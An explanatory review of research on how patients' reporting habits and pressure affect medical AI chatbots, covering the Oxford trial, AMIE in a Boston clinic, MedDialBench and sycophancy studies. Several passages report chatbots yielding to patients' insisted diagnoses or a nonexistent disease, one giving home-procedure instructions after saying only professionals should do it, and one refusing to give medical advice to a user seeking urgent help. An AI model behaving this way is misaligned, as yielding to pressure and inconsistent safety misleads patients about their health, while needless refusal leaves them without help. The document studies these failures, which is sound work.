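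Patients often over-report symptoms for reasons unrelated to personal gain. Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues found that patients who had trouble recognising and describing their feelings over-reported more. The correlation was 0.35 even among those who expected no outside benefit, such as help with housing or work. *When Patients Overreport Symptoms* (Harald Merckelbach and colleagues, 2019) describes other causes, including inattention and misleading suggestions.

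The Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* summarises some of the experiments behind that argument. People with mild brain injuries reported more symptoms when they went through a checklist than when they recalled symptoms unaided. In another experiment, students rated their symptoms on a five-point scale, and researchers secretly raised two of the ratings by two points. 63% didn't notice the changes when the researchers discussed the answers with them, and a week later these students rated the altered symptoms higher than the others. A doctor model that recites long lists of symptoms, or sums up the patient's answers wrongly, could plausibly lead patients to give false information in the same way.

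The same summary estimates that 15% to 20% of participants may answer online survey items carelessly. Careless answers could inflate the rates for the rarer items in Levy and colleagues' surveys. If 15% of respondents had picked yes or no at random, they alone would have produced a "yes" rate of 7.5% on every item, close to the 8.8% of the older sample who admitted to taking someone else's prescription medicine.

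### How often patients press for a conclusion

Li and colleagues' collection contains 275 dialogues with self-diagnosis, 261 with resistance to care, 91 with contradictions and 65 with factual inaccuracies. They selected dialogues that contained at least one of these behaviours, so the counts don't show how common each behaviour is among all consultations. Even the ranking is doubtful, because someone reading a transcript can see a patient arguing with the doctor but can't detect facts the patient left out or a plausible lie.

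The pressure users put on chatbots in real conversations is usually mild. Paruchuri and colleagues found that about 23% of messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading questions, where the user asked, for example, whether a particular drug would work for their condition instead of which drug would be best. Only about 2% of conversations contained open disagreement or distress.

Many leading questions are harmless because the user has a suitable treatment in mind. Two clinicians reviewed the same 75 leading questions, and both agreed that in 18 (24%) the user was asking about something inappropriate. In one conversation, a user wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions.

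## What happens when real people consult the AI

Surveys and transcripts show roughly how often patients leave things out or press for a conclusion, but not how much this affects the advice they get. To measure that, researchers have to let ordinary people use a chatbot and then check what they conclude. Bean and colleagues did this in a randomised trial at Oxford University, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026.

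The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and randomly assigned them to four groups that each resembled the national population. Three groups each had a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which one they had. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each person received £2.25 and worked through up to two vignettes, until every group had produced 600 answers.

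Three doctors wrote the ten vignettes and revised them until all three agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each vignette also included irrelevant details of daily life and medical history, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

Participants then chose the health service the patient needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. The right answer was the one the three doctors had chosen. Participants were also asked to name every medical condition that seemed relevant. Four other doctors had listed possible diagnoses without knowing the intended ones, and a participant scored if at least one condition they named was on the combined list. Wrong guesses were not penalized, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.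 Software matched their answers to the list, allowing for misspellings. It made four mistakes on 200 answers that the researchers also marked by hand, so marking errors can't explain much of the result.

### Two separate losses of accuracy

Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full vignettes and asked it the same questions, without participants. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants used the models, accuracy fell in two stages.

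| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at any point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the score drops by about 26 points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 points from the second to the third. More than half of the loss therefore occurs after the chatbot has named a relevant condition. At most about half of the participants whose chatbot named a relevant condition included one in their answer.

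The table somewhat exaggerates the second loss. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants named 1.33, and a longer list is more likely to contain a match. But participants knew they should name every relevant condition, so those who left out the right one probably did not understand that it mattered.

The gap between the models alone and participants using them was smaller for judging urgency, mainly because the models were not very good at it themselves. The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases, while participants with a chatbot did so in less than 44.2%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgently care was needed.

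The control group judged urgency about as well as the chatbot users and was better at identifying conditions. Its members' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group's success rate was no more than about 48%. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had marked as red flags. The doctors drafted the vignettes from British clinical guidance, which may have helped people who looked up the symptoms on the National Health Service's website. Even so, people given a model that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time were worse at naming one than people who used their usual methods.

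### Why the chatbots missed conditions they could recognise

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine did not.

The participants probably left out information because they didn't know which facts mattered. Shame and poor memory, two common reasons for missing information in a clinic, are unlikely explanations, because the participants had just read all the facts and the illness wasn't theirs. Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper on how chatbots handle a patient's first account, cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors reached after reading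 the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the one they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new patients.

The Oxford chatbots rarely asked questions. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate twelve of the longest conversations from two of the vignettes, using a scale designed for medical school applicants. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 earned a positive mark for "structuring", which covers how well a doctor organises the conversation and obtains the essential facts.

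One of the better conversations began with a user who mentioned only a pain in the tummy. The chatbot expressed sympathy and asked about food and stress. The user then described a bad pain that lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. These symptoms fit gallstones, one of the illnesses in the trial, but the chatbot suggested indigestion and recommended smaller meals. It did not ask where the pain was or whether the user had a fever or vomiting, and the user had to ask whether to see a doctor.

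The chatbot sometimes made errors even when it had the facts. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, it began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most dangerous example, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One participant's chatbot correctly advised seeking emergency care, while the other's recommended lying down in a dark room. A consistency test could catch that error, because the two messages contained much the same facts.

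Participants' questions also shaped the answers. Several participants asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invites a reply about little besides stress. One participant held back symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later.

### Why people did not use the right answer

Only 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

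Amelung and colleagues quote a conversation in which a user playing a 26-year-old new mother asked for urgent medical help, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. When she described exhaustion and breathlessness, it brought up angina and heart attacks. She added that she had nearly fainted and looked pale, and that a friend suspected postnatal depression. The chatbot then listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, without indicating which was most likely. Because anaemia was one of the illnesses in the trial, this conversation counts as a success in the middle row of the table, but someone without medical training had little reason to choose anaemia over a heart attack or postnatal depression.

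Advice about urgency could be just as hard to use. Another user reported months of abdominal pain and two bouts of vomiting in a week. The chatbot called this a cause for concern, but when the user asked whether to be seen that day, it twice replied that it could not find the information.

Without a ranking or an explanation, people rely on other cues. Two participants in the sample of 30 seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes. The trial produced 1,800 conversations, so these samples are too small to give reliable rates for any of these behaviours.

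Tests such as AgentClinic and ClinDEF score only the doctor model's diagnosis. They can detect errors caused by patients leaving out information, if their simulated patients do so as real people do, but they can't detect whether users understand the diagnosis. A system could score 90% on such a test and still leave most of its users mistaken about what condition they have.

### The same task with simulated patients

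Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, using the cooperative patient prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. The simulated patient read the vignette, consulted one of the three models and answered both questions itself. They ran each pairing of vignette and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for people. The models alone achieved 94.9%, so part of the drop may come from splitting the task between two parties that have to communicate, even when both are language models. The simulated patients judged urgency correctly in 57.3% of cases, almost the same rate as the models alone.

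The simulated patients were also much more uniform than people. For 26 of the 30 pairings, they chose the right level of urgency in all ten runs or in none. A developer who relied on these runs would conclude that the system handles some illnesses perfectly and always fails on others. With people, success on a given vignette also depended on who was asking and how they asked.

A simulation could overestimate accuracy and still be useful if the vignettes that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line relating the average simulated score on each vignette to the average human score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score ten points higher on one vignette than on another, people do too. A slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores don't help predict the human ones.

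| Slope of human scores against simulated scores | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

With only ten vignettes per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a weak relationship for conditions, but not a slope near 1. Exam scores were no better at predicting participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same illnesses, while participants using that model scored below 20%.

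These results apply to one prompt and one model playing the patient. They don't establish how well a simulated patient would predict human results if it were instructed to forget or misunderstand things.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that could only slightly help people identify their condition, because the old models already scored 94.9% when given the full vignette. Closing the remaining five points would still leave a gap of about 60 points between the models alone and the people using them. To help more people name the right condition, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its conclusion clearer. More knowledge could plausibly improve advice about urgency a good deal, since the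 old models misjudged urgency in more than 40% of cases.

The invented illnesses are a second limitation, and it isn't clear which way they bias the results. Participants had an accurate written account of the symptoms, which real patients lack. But real patients can answer questions that a vignette doesn't cover, and they have more reason to persist than participants who were paid £2.25.

No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford design with models from 2025 or 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relied on the Oxford figures as evidence about use by patients. Its own experiment tested whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude asked key questions first and corrected unsafe plans, with and without a short added instruction. It did not measure what users took away from the conversation.

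The closest match is a Chinese trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared AI-assisted searches for health information with conventional internet searches. The study is about five times the size of the Oxford trial, but its results do not appear to be out yet.

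There is better evidence that changing the method can reduce the first loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a Google system to users of the Fitbit app, and 13,917 people described their real symptoms to it between June 2025 and April 2026. The software randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the system. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed only to stick to health, so the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. Two used the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own.

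All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the model asks questions therefore seems to matter more than where the questions come from. This result comes from people with real complaints, but the model is no longer new.

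However, Breda and colleagues could score only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, about 9% of the total. People who recovered at home, or who should have seen a doctor and didn't, were unlikely to be among them. Breda and colleagues also scored the system's list rather than what users concluded from it, so the study doesn't measure the second loss. They attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or distorted information from laypeople, but the Oxford figures don't support this, since most of the drop came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

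So the first loss has probably narrowed for systems that interview their users. Whether the second has narrowed is unknown.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran the most detailed study of real patients, using AMIE at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, a notice by Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's Google authors, marked its publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

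AMIE interviews the patient, using a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts to choose its questions. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the patient's account and invites the patient to correct the summary. It then presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor at the upcoming appointment.

Of the 100 patients who completed a conversation, 98 went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list, counting very close suggestions as matches. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases, but was AMIE's first suggestion in only 56% (55 patients).

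The final diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The clinic's doctors were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the visit, and in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned, they had evidently had a chance to read them. A doctor who has read a plausible diagnosis may be more likely to make it. AMIE was slightly more accurate in the 52 cases without a confirming test than in the 46 with one, but the difference was not significant, and complaints that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

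Every patient used AMIE, so the study has no comparison group and can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues did compare AMIE with the clinic's doctors on the same patients. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated the diagnoses about equally, but rated the doctors' plans better on cost and practicality. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it had only the chat, while the doctors could examine the patient and consult the medical record, and many also had AMIE's transcript. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the doctors would have done without AMIE.

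The supervising physicians could stop a conversation if there was a risk that someone would come to harm, if the patient was seriously distressed, if the advice was potentially harmful, or if the patient asked them to. They never did, but the version that Brodeur and colleagues posted in March 2026 describes three smaller interventions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The supervisors also spoke to every patient afterwards to clear up any errors. By the rule of three, having no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

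AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose during conversations but was unrelated to whether they were right. Conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis tended to be on the right track from the first exchange, and extra questions did not correct the others. One Oxford participant trusted an AI because it seemed sure. If AMIE's tone reflects its confidence, a patient who trusts it for that reason would be relying on a poor guide to its accuracy.

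Brodeur and colleagues did not test what patients believed they had after the chat. The 56% and 90% therefore correspond to the middle row of the Oxford table, and the second loss remains unmeasured for AMIE as well. That loss may matter less here, because a doctor was about to see the patient and could correct a misunderstanding.

### How well volunteers with appointments represent the public

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. Only 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part, of whom 114 started and 100 finished. Recruitment was slow, so the team raised the payment from $25 to $50 halfway through.

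The participants resembled the clinic's other urgent-care patients in sex and ethnicity but were younger. People over 60 made more than half of all visits, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or over. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed long conversations because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. The study therefore included relatively few of the patients who were hardest to interview. Just over half of the participants felt extremely confident filling in medical forms by themselves.

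Having an appointment probably matters more than age. These patients had already decided that they needed a doctor, and clinic staff had decided that they didn't need an ambulance. Those are the main questions for someone at home with chest pain. Patients who expect to see a doctor within days also have less reason to hide things that the doctor can look up. The patients in this study also knew that a physician was watching the chat, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from confronting AMIE with things they had read online. They may therefore have pressured AMIE over its conclusions less often than people do when they use AI privately.

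Even in this group, the recorded complaint was not always the real one. Two people who started a conversation actually wanted to discuss something else, one a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem. The team excluded them because the study's rules did not allow either topic.

Larger trials are adding the comparison group that the Boston study lacked, but most of them also recruit people who are already on their way to a doctor:

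- *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* assigned patients at random to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to go without it before seeing a specialist. Its main outcomes were the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and the ease of communication.
- *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave randomly chosen patients of a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, a link to a chatbot as soon as they had booked an appointment, on average a day before the visit.
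- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two structured assistants. Users of the assistants more often felt prepared for their visit, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive, but medical safety was similarly high in all three groups.

Feeling prepared has some value, but a person can feel prepared and still be wrong about what condition they have. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* also announces a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

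Accuracy in use is a sum across kinds of patient, and the Boston result supplies the figure for one kind: an English speaker who has volunteered, owns a computer and will soon see a doctor. AMIE sent none of the Boston patients to emergency care, so its ability to recognise a real patient who needs such care is still untested.

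## Which patient behaviours cause the most wrong diagnoses

The participants in the Oxford trial left things out, asked leading questions and misread the replies, often in the same conversation, so the trial can't show how much each behaviour contributed to wrong diagnoses. With simulated patients, a tester can introduce one behaviour at a time and keep the illness the same. *MedDialBench*, posted in April 2026, is probably the most systematic test of this kind so far.

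Its designers took 107 OSCE cases and had a language model list the 8 to 16 facts that each patient could report. They then varied five traits: how consistent the patient's story is, how well the patient understands the illness, how clearly they speak, how much they disclose, and how they treat the doctor. Every trait has a cooperative, a moderate and an extreme level, and the moderate and extreme levels come with a script for each case, such as a list of facts to hide. The 17 resulting settings are one fully cooperative patient, ten patients with a single difficult trait, and six who combine two extreme traits.

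Five models current at the time acted as doctors: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each had one consultation of up to 20 turns with every patient, then named a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients because it followed the scripts best in a pilot.

The team kept only the 85 cases that at least one of the five models had solved with the cooperative patient, which left 85 × 17 × 5 = 7,225 dialogues. The other 22 cases needed a physical examination or a scan. Average accuracy with cooperative patients was 78.8% on the 85 cases but would be about 63% if the discarded cases counted as errors, so the differences between patients are more informative than the scores. Choosing cases this way could exaggerate the drops in accuracy, since some of the original successes may have been lucky. But accuracy did not drop with vague or incoherent patients,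 so the exaggeration is probably small.

| What the patient does | Average accuracy | Change in points | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates fully | 78.8% | – | – |
| Invents or distorts facts | 56.5% | −22.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Denies findings outright | 68.5% | −10.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Dominates the conversation | 70.6% | −8.2 | 1 of 5 |
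| Is impatient | 72.2% | −6.6 | 1 of 5 |
| Only partly understands the illness | 73.0% | −5.9 | 1 of 5 |
| Contradicts themselves occasionally | 75.8% | −3.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Is reluctant to disclose | 76.0% | −2.8 | 0 of 5 |
| Speaks vaguely | 79.5% | +0.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2% | +2.4 | 0 of 5 |

Each model's diagnostic accuracy fell by 19 to 31 percentage points when patients invented or distorted facts, compared with 6 to 14 points when they withheld information. Each of the 85 cases accounts for 1.2 points, so the order of the behaviours in the middle of the table could easily change if the test were repeated. The result for invented and distorted facts is much more certain.

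That setting, which *MedDialBench* calls "fabricating", covers two different behaviours. In one script, a dizzy patient contradicts himself or herself, first denying vomiting and later admitting it, and first saying the episode lasted 10 to 15 minutes but then agreeing it was closer to three. In another, the patient invents a pounding headache, neck pain and diarrhoea. The average drop of 22 points combines both behaviours, so it can't show which causes more wrong diagnoses. The drop was 3 points when patients contradicted themselves only occasionally, which suggests that invented symptoms may be the larger problem.

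### Why more questions recover missing facts but do not correct false ones

*MedDialBench* also measured the share of the patient's listed facts that came out in each dialogue. This share fell by about 8 percentage points when patients withheld facts and by about 6 when they fabricated them. Yet the doctor models' accuracy fell more than twice as much with fabricating patients as with withholding ones. The false facts seem to have misled the models even when the true ones were available.

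A doctor model can often get a missing fact by asking one question. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient with swollen lips who says she takes a blood pressure pill but names it only if the doctor model asks which one. Some blood pressure drugs cause this swelling, so the answer could settle the diagnosis. A doctor model that doesn't ask may reason sensibly from the facts it has and still miss the diagnosis. In one *MedDialBench* case, a patient with the bleeding disorder haemophilia hid their bruises, swollen joints and family history, and the doctor models diagnosed the problem as bleeding after a tooth extraction.

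Models that asked more questions were better at recovering hidden facts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 usually took 17 or 18 turns with cooperative patients, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 9 to 11. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, the first two models lost 10 and 12 points of accuracy, while the other two lost 14 and 17. Qwen 3.5 Plus was an exception, as it took about 12 turns but lost only 6 points.

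The scripts also let the doctor model recover hidden facts. In the example printed in *MedDialBench*, the withholding patient reveals a fact once the doctor model asks about it directly, explains why it matters and offers reassurance. This may be realistic for someone who is embarrassed, but reassurance won't help a patient who has forgotten the fact.

False information is harder to deal with because a follow-up question about an invented symptom tends to produce another false answer. A judge model classified the doctor models as misled by false information in 22% to 32% of these consultations, however many questions they asked. This estimate is rough because a second judge model agreed only moderately with the first on which errors to attribute to the patient.

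When a patient invents symptoms, a model can still reach the right diagnosis by asking about something else. The patient who invented a headache and a painful neck had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiff muscles and confusion. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis, which fits the invented symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medication, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right. Asking about medication is a routine part of taking a history, so a model that always asks has some protection against a misleading account. In a clinic, examinations, blood tests and medical records offer more protection, but *MedDialBench* includes none of these.

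Even when patients are truthful, choosing the right questions seems to matter more than asking many. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into simulated consultations and found that most doctor models stopped improving in accuracy after 6 to 12 turns. They also gave 60 hard cases to three resident physicians, who questioned the same simulated patient as the models. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases in about 7 turns, while five models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, diagnosed 27% in about 12.

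### When a patient combines two behaviours

Two difficult behaviours can do more damage together than their separate effects would predict. *MedDialBench* measures this with a ratio:

ratio = (accuracy with both behaviours × accuracy with a cooperative patient) ÷ (accuracy with the first alone × accuracy with the second alone)

GPT-5.4's accuracy was 82.4% with cooperative patients, 63.5% with fabricating patients and 74.1% with withholding patients. If each behaviour removed the same fraction of correct diagnoses whether or not the other was present, accuracy with patients who did both would be 63.5 × 74.1 ÷ 82.4, or about 57.1%. It was 47.1%, so the ratio of actual to expected accuracy is 47.1 ÷ 57.1, or about 0.82. A ratio below 1 means the two behaviours together reduce accuracy more than they would if their effects were independent.

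| Combination | Average accuracy | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and withholding | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| Fabricating and incoherent | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| Fabricating and denying findings | 37.4% | 0.78 |
| Withholding and dominating | 67.3% | 1.09 |
| Withholding and incoherent | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| Withholding and denying findings | 60.0% | 0.99 |

Only the combinations with fabrication have ratios well below 1. The same pattern appears in individual cases. Among cases that a model had solved with the cooperative patient and with each behaviour separately, it failed 35% to 44% when the combination included fabrication and 11% to 16% when it didn't. Each consultation took place only once, so some of these failures are surely due to chance.

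In one case, fabricating and withholding together caused errors that neither caused alone. A 59-year-old man had positional vertigo, with dizziness that began when he rolled over in bed and passed after about three minutes. All five models recognised it when he only fabricated, because the trigger and true duration still came out, and when he only withheld, because he revealed the hidden facts when questioned. When he did both, he exaggerated the duration and kept back the details that would have corrected it, and four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. The fifth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, asked whether the dizziness had started straight after he moved his head, and diagnosed him correctly.

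The paper gives two versions of what this man made up. Its main text mentions slurred speech and blurred vision, which point strongly to a stroke, but the script in its appendix contains only the contradictions about vomiting, duration and recovery. The difference affects how to interpret the result, because overestimating how long a dizzy spell lasted is far more common than inventing slurred speech.

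Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model with cooperative patients, at 90.6%, but it also had the largest drop, falling 54 points to 36.5% when patients both fabricated and denied findings. The drop was partly so large because its initial accuracy was so high. In this setting, its worst, it kept about 40% of that accuracy, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 kept in their worst settings. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.4 with cooperative patients, but less accurate when patients only fabricated findings, scoring 60.0% to GPT-5.4's 63.5%. Gemini was also the only one of the five models run with extended reasoning, which did not prevent the drop.

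### Whether unclear speech is harmless

The *MedDialBench* results are not a good reason for testers to ignore unclear speech. Its incoherent patients were talkative, and their rambling answers revealed slightly more facts than the cooperative patient's did. A patient who is both unclear and brief might cause more trouble, but *MedDialBench* acknowledges that it did not test this. When patients fabricated, adding incoherence lowered average accuracy by a further 16 points, and DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell to 28.2%.

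*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and reports less reassuring results. It started with a plain simulated patient and made it more realistic in layers, similar to how Mansouri and colleagues tested doctor models with clear and noisy versions of a patient. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played both doctor and patient.

| Patient | Accuracy | Share of relevant facts obtained |
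|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Plus a limit of three facts per reply | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Plus vague, everyday wording | 52.0% | 39.7% |
| Plus faulty memory, misunderstandings and emotion | 51.4% | 39.5% |

The largest drop, almost 5 points, came with vague wording. The experiment always added the layers in the same order, so it can't show how vague wording would affect diagnosis when a patient speaks without a limit. The small effect of the final step doesn't prove that faulty memory is harmless, because that step measures only what memory and emotion add when the patient is already vague.

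Mohamed and colleagues also found that the patient's wording affected accuracy. Each of their cases has several versions of the patient with the same underlying facts, and accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated version than with the most educated one. However, the versions can emphasise different facts. In one heart failure case, one version of the patient talked about eating too much salt, while a better-educated version reported rapid weight gain and swelling.

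These results are compatible if unclear speech lowers accuracy mainly by reducing the useful information the doctor model receives. Accuracy fell in Gong and colleagues' test, where vague patients revealed fewer facts, but held steady in *MedDialBench*, where incoherent patients revealed slightly more. Model strength may also matter, since GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than the five models in *MedDialBench*.

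### Patients who favour one diagnosis

Patients can also lower accuracy through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, even when they hide and invent nothing. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 MedQA exam questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Their simulated patient adopted a plausible wrong answer, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down the others without leaving any out. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor model chose from the four answers.

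| Doctor model (all from 2024) | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing with the biased patient, and 81% of its errors matched the answer the patient wanted. Random errors would match that answer a third of the time. Even for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell the least among the six conversational models, 47% of errors matched it.

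The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Zuo and colleagues therefore had another model talk to the patient and o1-mini choose the diagnosis from the transcript. With GPT-3.5 Turbo talking to biased patients, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. But o1-mini scored 78.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo's transcripts with neutral patients, so the bias still lowered accuracy by about 15 points, compared with only 2 when o1-mini held the conversation itself. The first model may already have asked the wrong questions or agreed with the patient before o1-mini reads the transcript.

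Zuo and colleagues warn that their results may overstate the effect of ordinary self-diagnosis, because their patients stick to one diagnosis throughout. The answer format may overstate it further, since the diagnosis the patient favours is always one of only four options.

Newer models resist pressure from patients better but are still vulnerable to it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Two were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models then behind the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT. The other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from Mistral-7B (2023) to two Qwen3.5 models (2026). The doctor model received the whole case at the start and ranked five possible diagnoses. The patient then insisted on a diagnosis three times without adding any medical facts, so any change in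 the model's answer was a response to pressure.

When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% across all nine models. When the patient claimed to have a disease that did not exist, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the claim, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model from Google, accepted it in half.

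These figures understate the instability, because a model can abandon its diagnosis without adopting the patient's. When patients pressed for a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. When patients expressed only mild doubt, without proposing a diagnosis, the nine models changed theirs in 65% of conversations on average. A change can also correct a mistake, so the loss of accuracy is a better measure of harm. On the exam cases, the accuracy of each of the two free models fell by about 12 points when patients pressed for a close alternative.

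This is more than GPT-4o lost in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests are too different to show a decline. Manoranjan and colleagues let the models answer freely, applied pressure after the first diagnosis and switched extended reasoning off. The o1-mini result gives some reason to expect smaller losses with reasoning on, but nobody seems to have repeated their test with it on. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

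### Why naturally occurring difficulty causes fewer failures

All of these drops were measured with patients instructed to be difficult. Li and colleagues instead used difficult messages from real or role-played consultations. Each of the 692 dialogues in their test, CPB-Bench, ends just after the patient contradicts themselves, says something false, diagnoses themselves or resists care. The doctor model then writes the next reply. A reply fails if, for example, it relies on contradictory information without trying to resolve the contradiction, or accepts the patient's own diagnosis without checking it. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and human reviewers confirmed them.

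Failure counts were low. In 692 dialogues, GPT-5, from 2025, failed twice and Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, failed 68 times, or about 10%. The other nine models, from 2023 to 2025, fell in between. Models had the most trouble with contradictions, which appeared in only 91 of the dialogues but accounted for 100 of the 189 failures. Across all 11 models, about 10% of replies to a contradiction failed, compared with 1.3% for self-diagnosis and under 1% for resistance to care. When Li and colleagues continued the 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, the doctor model corrected its mistake in only four.

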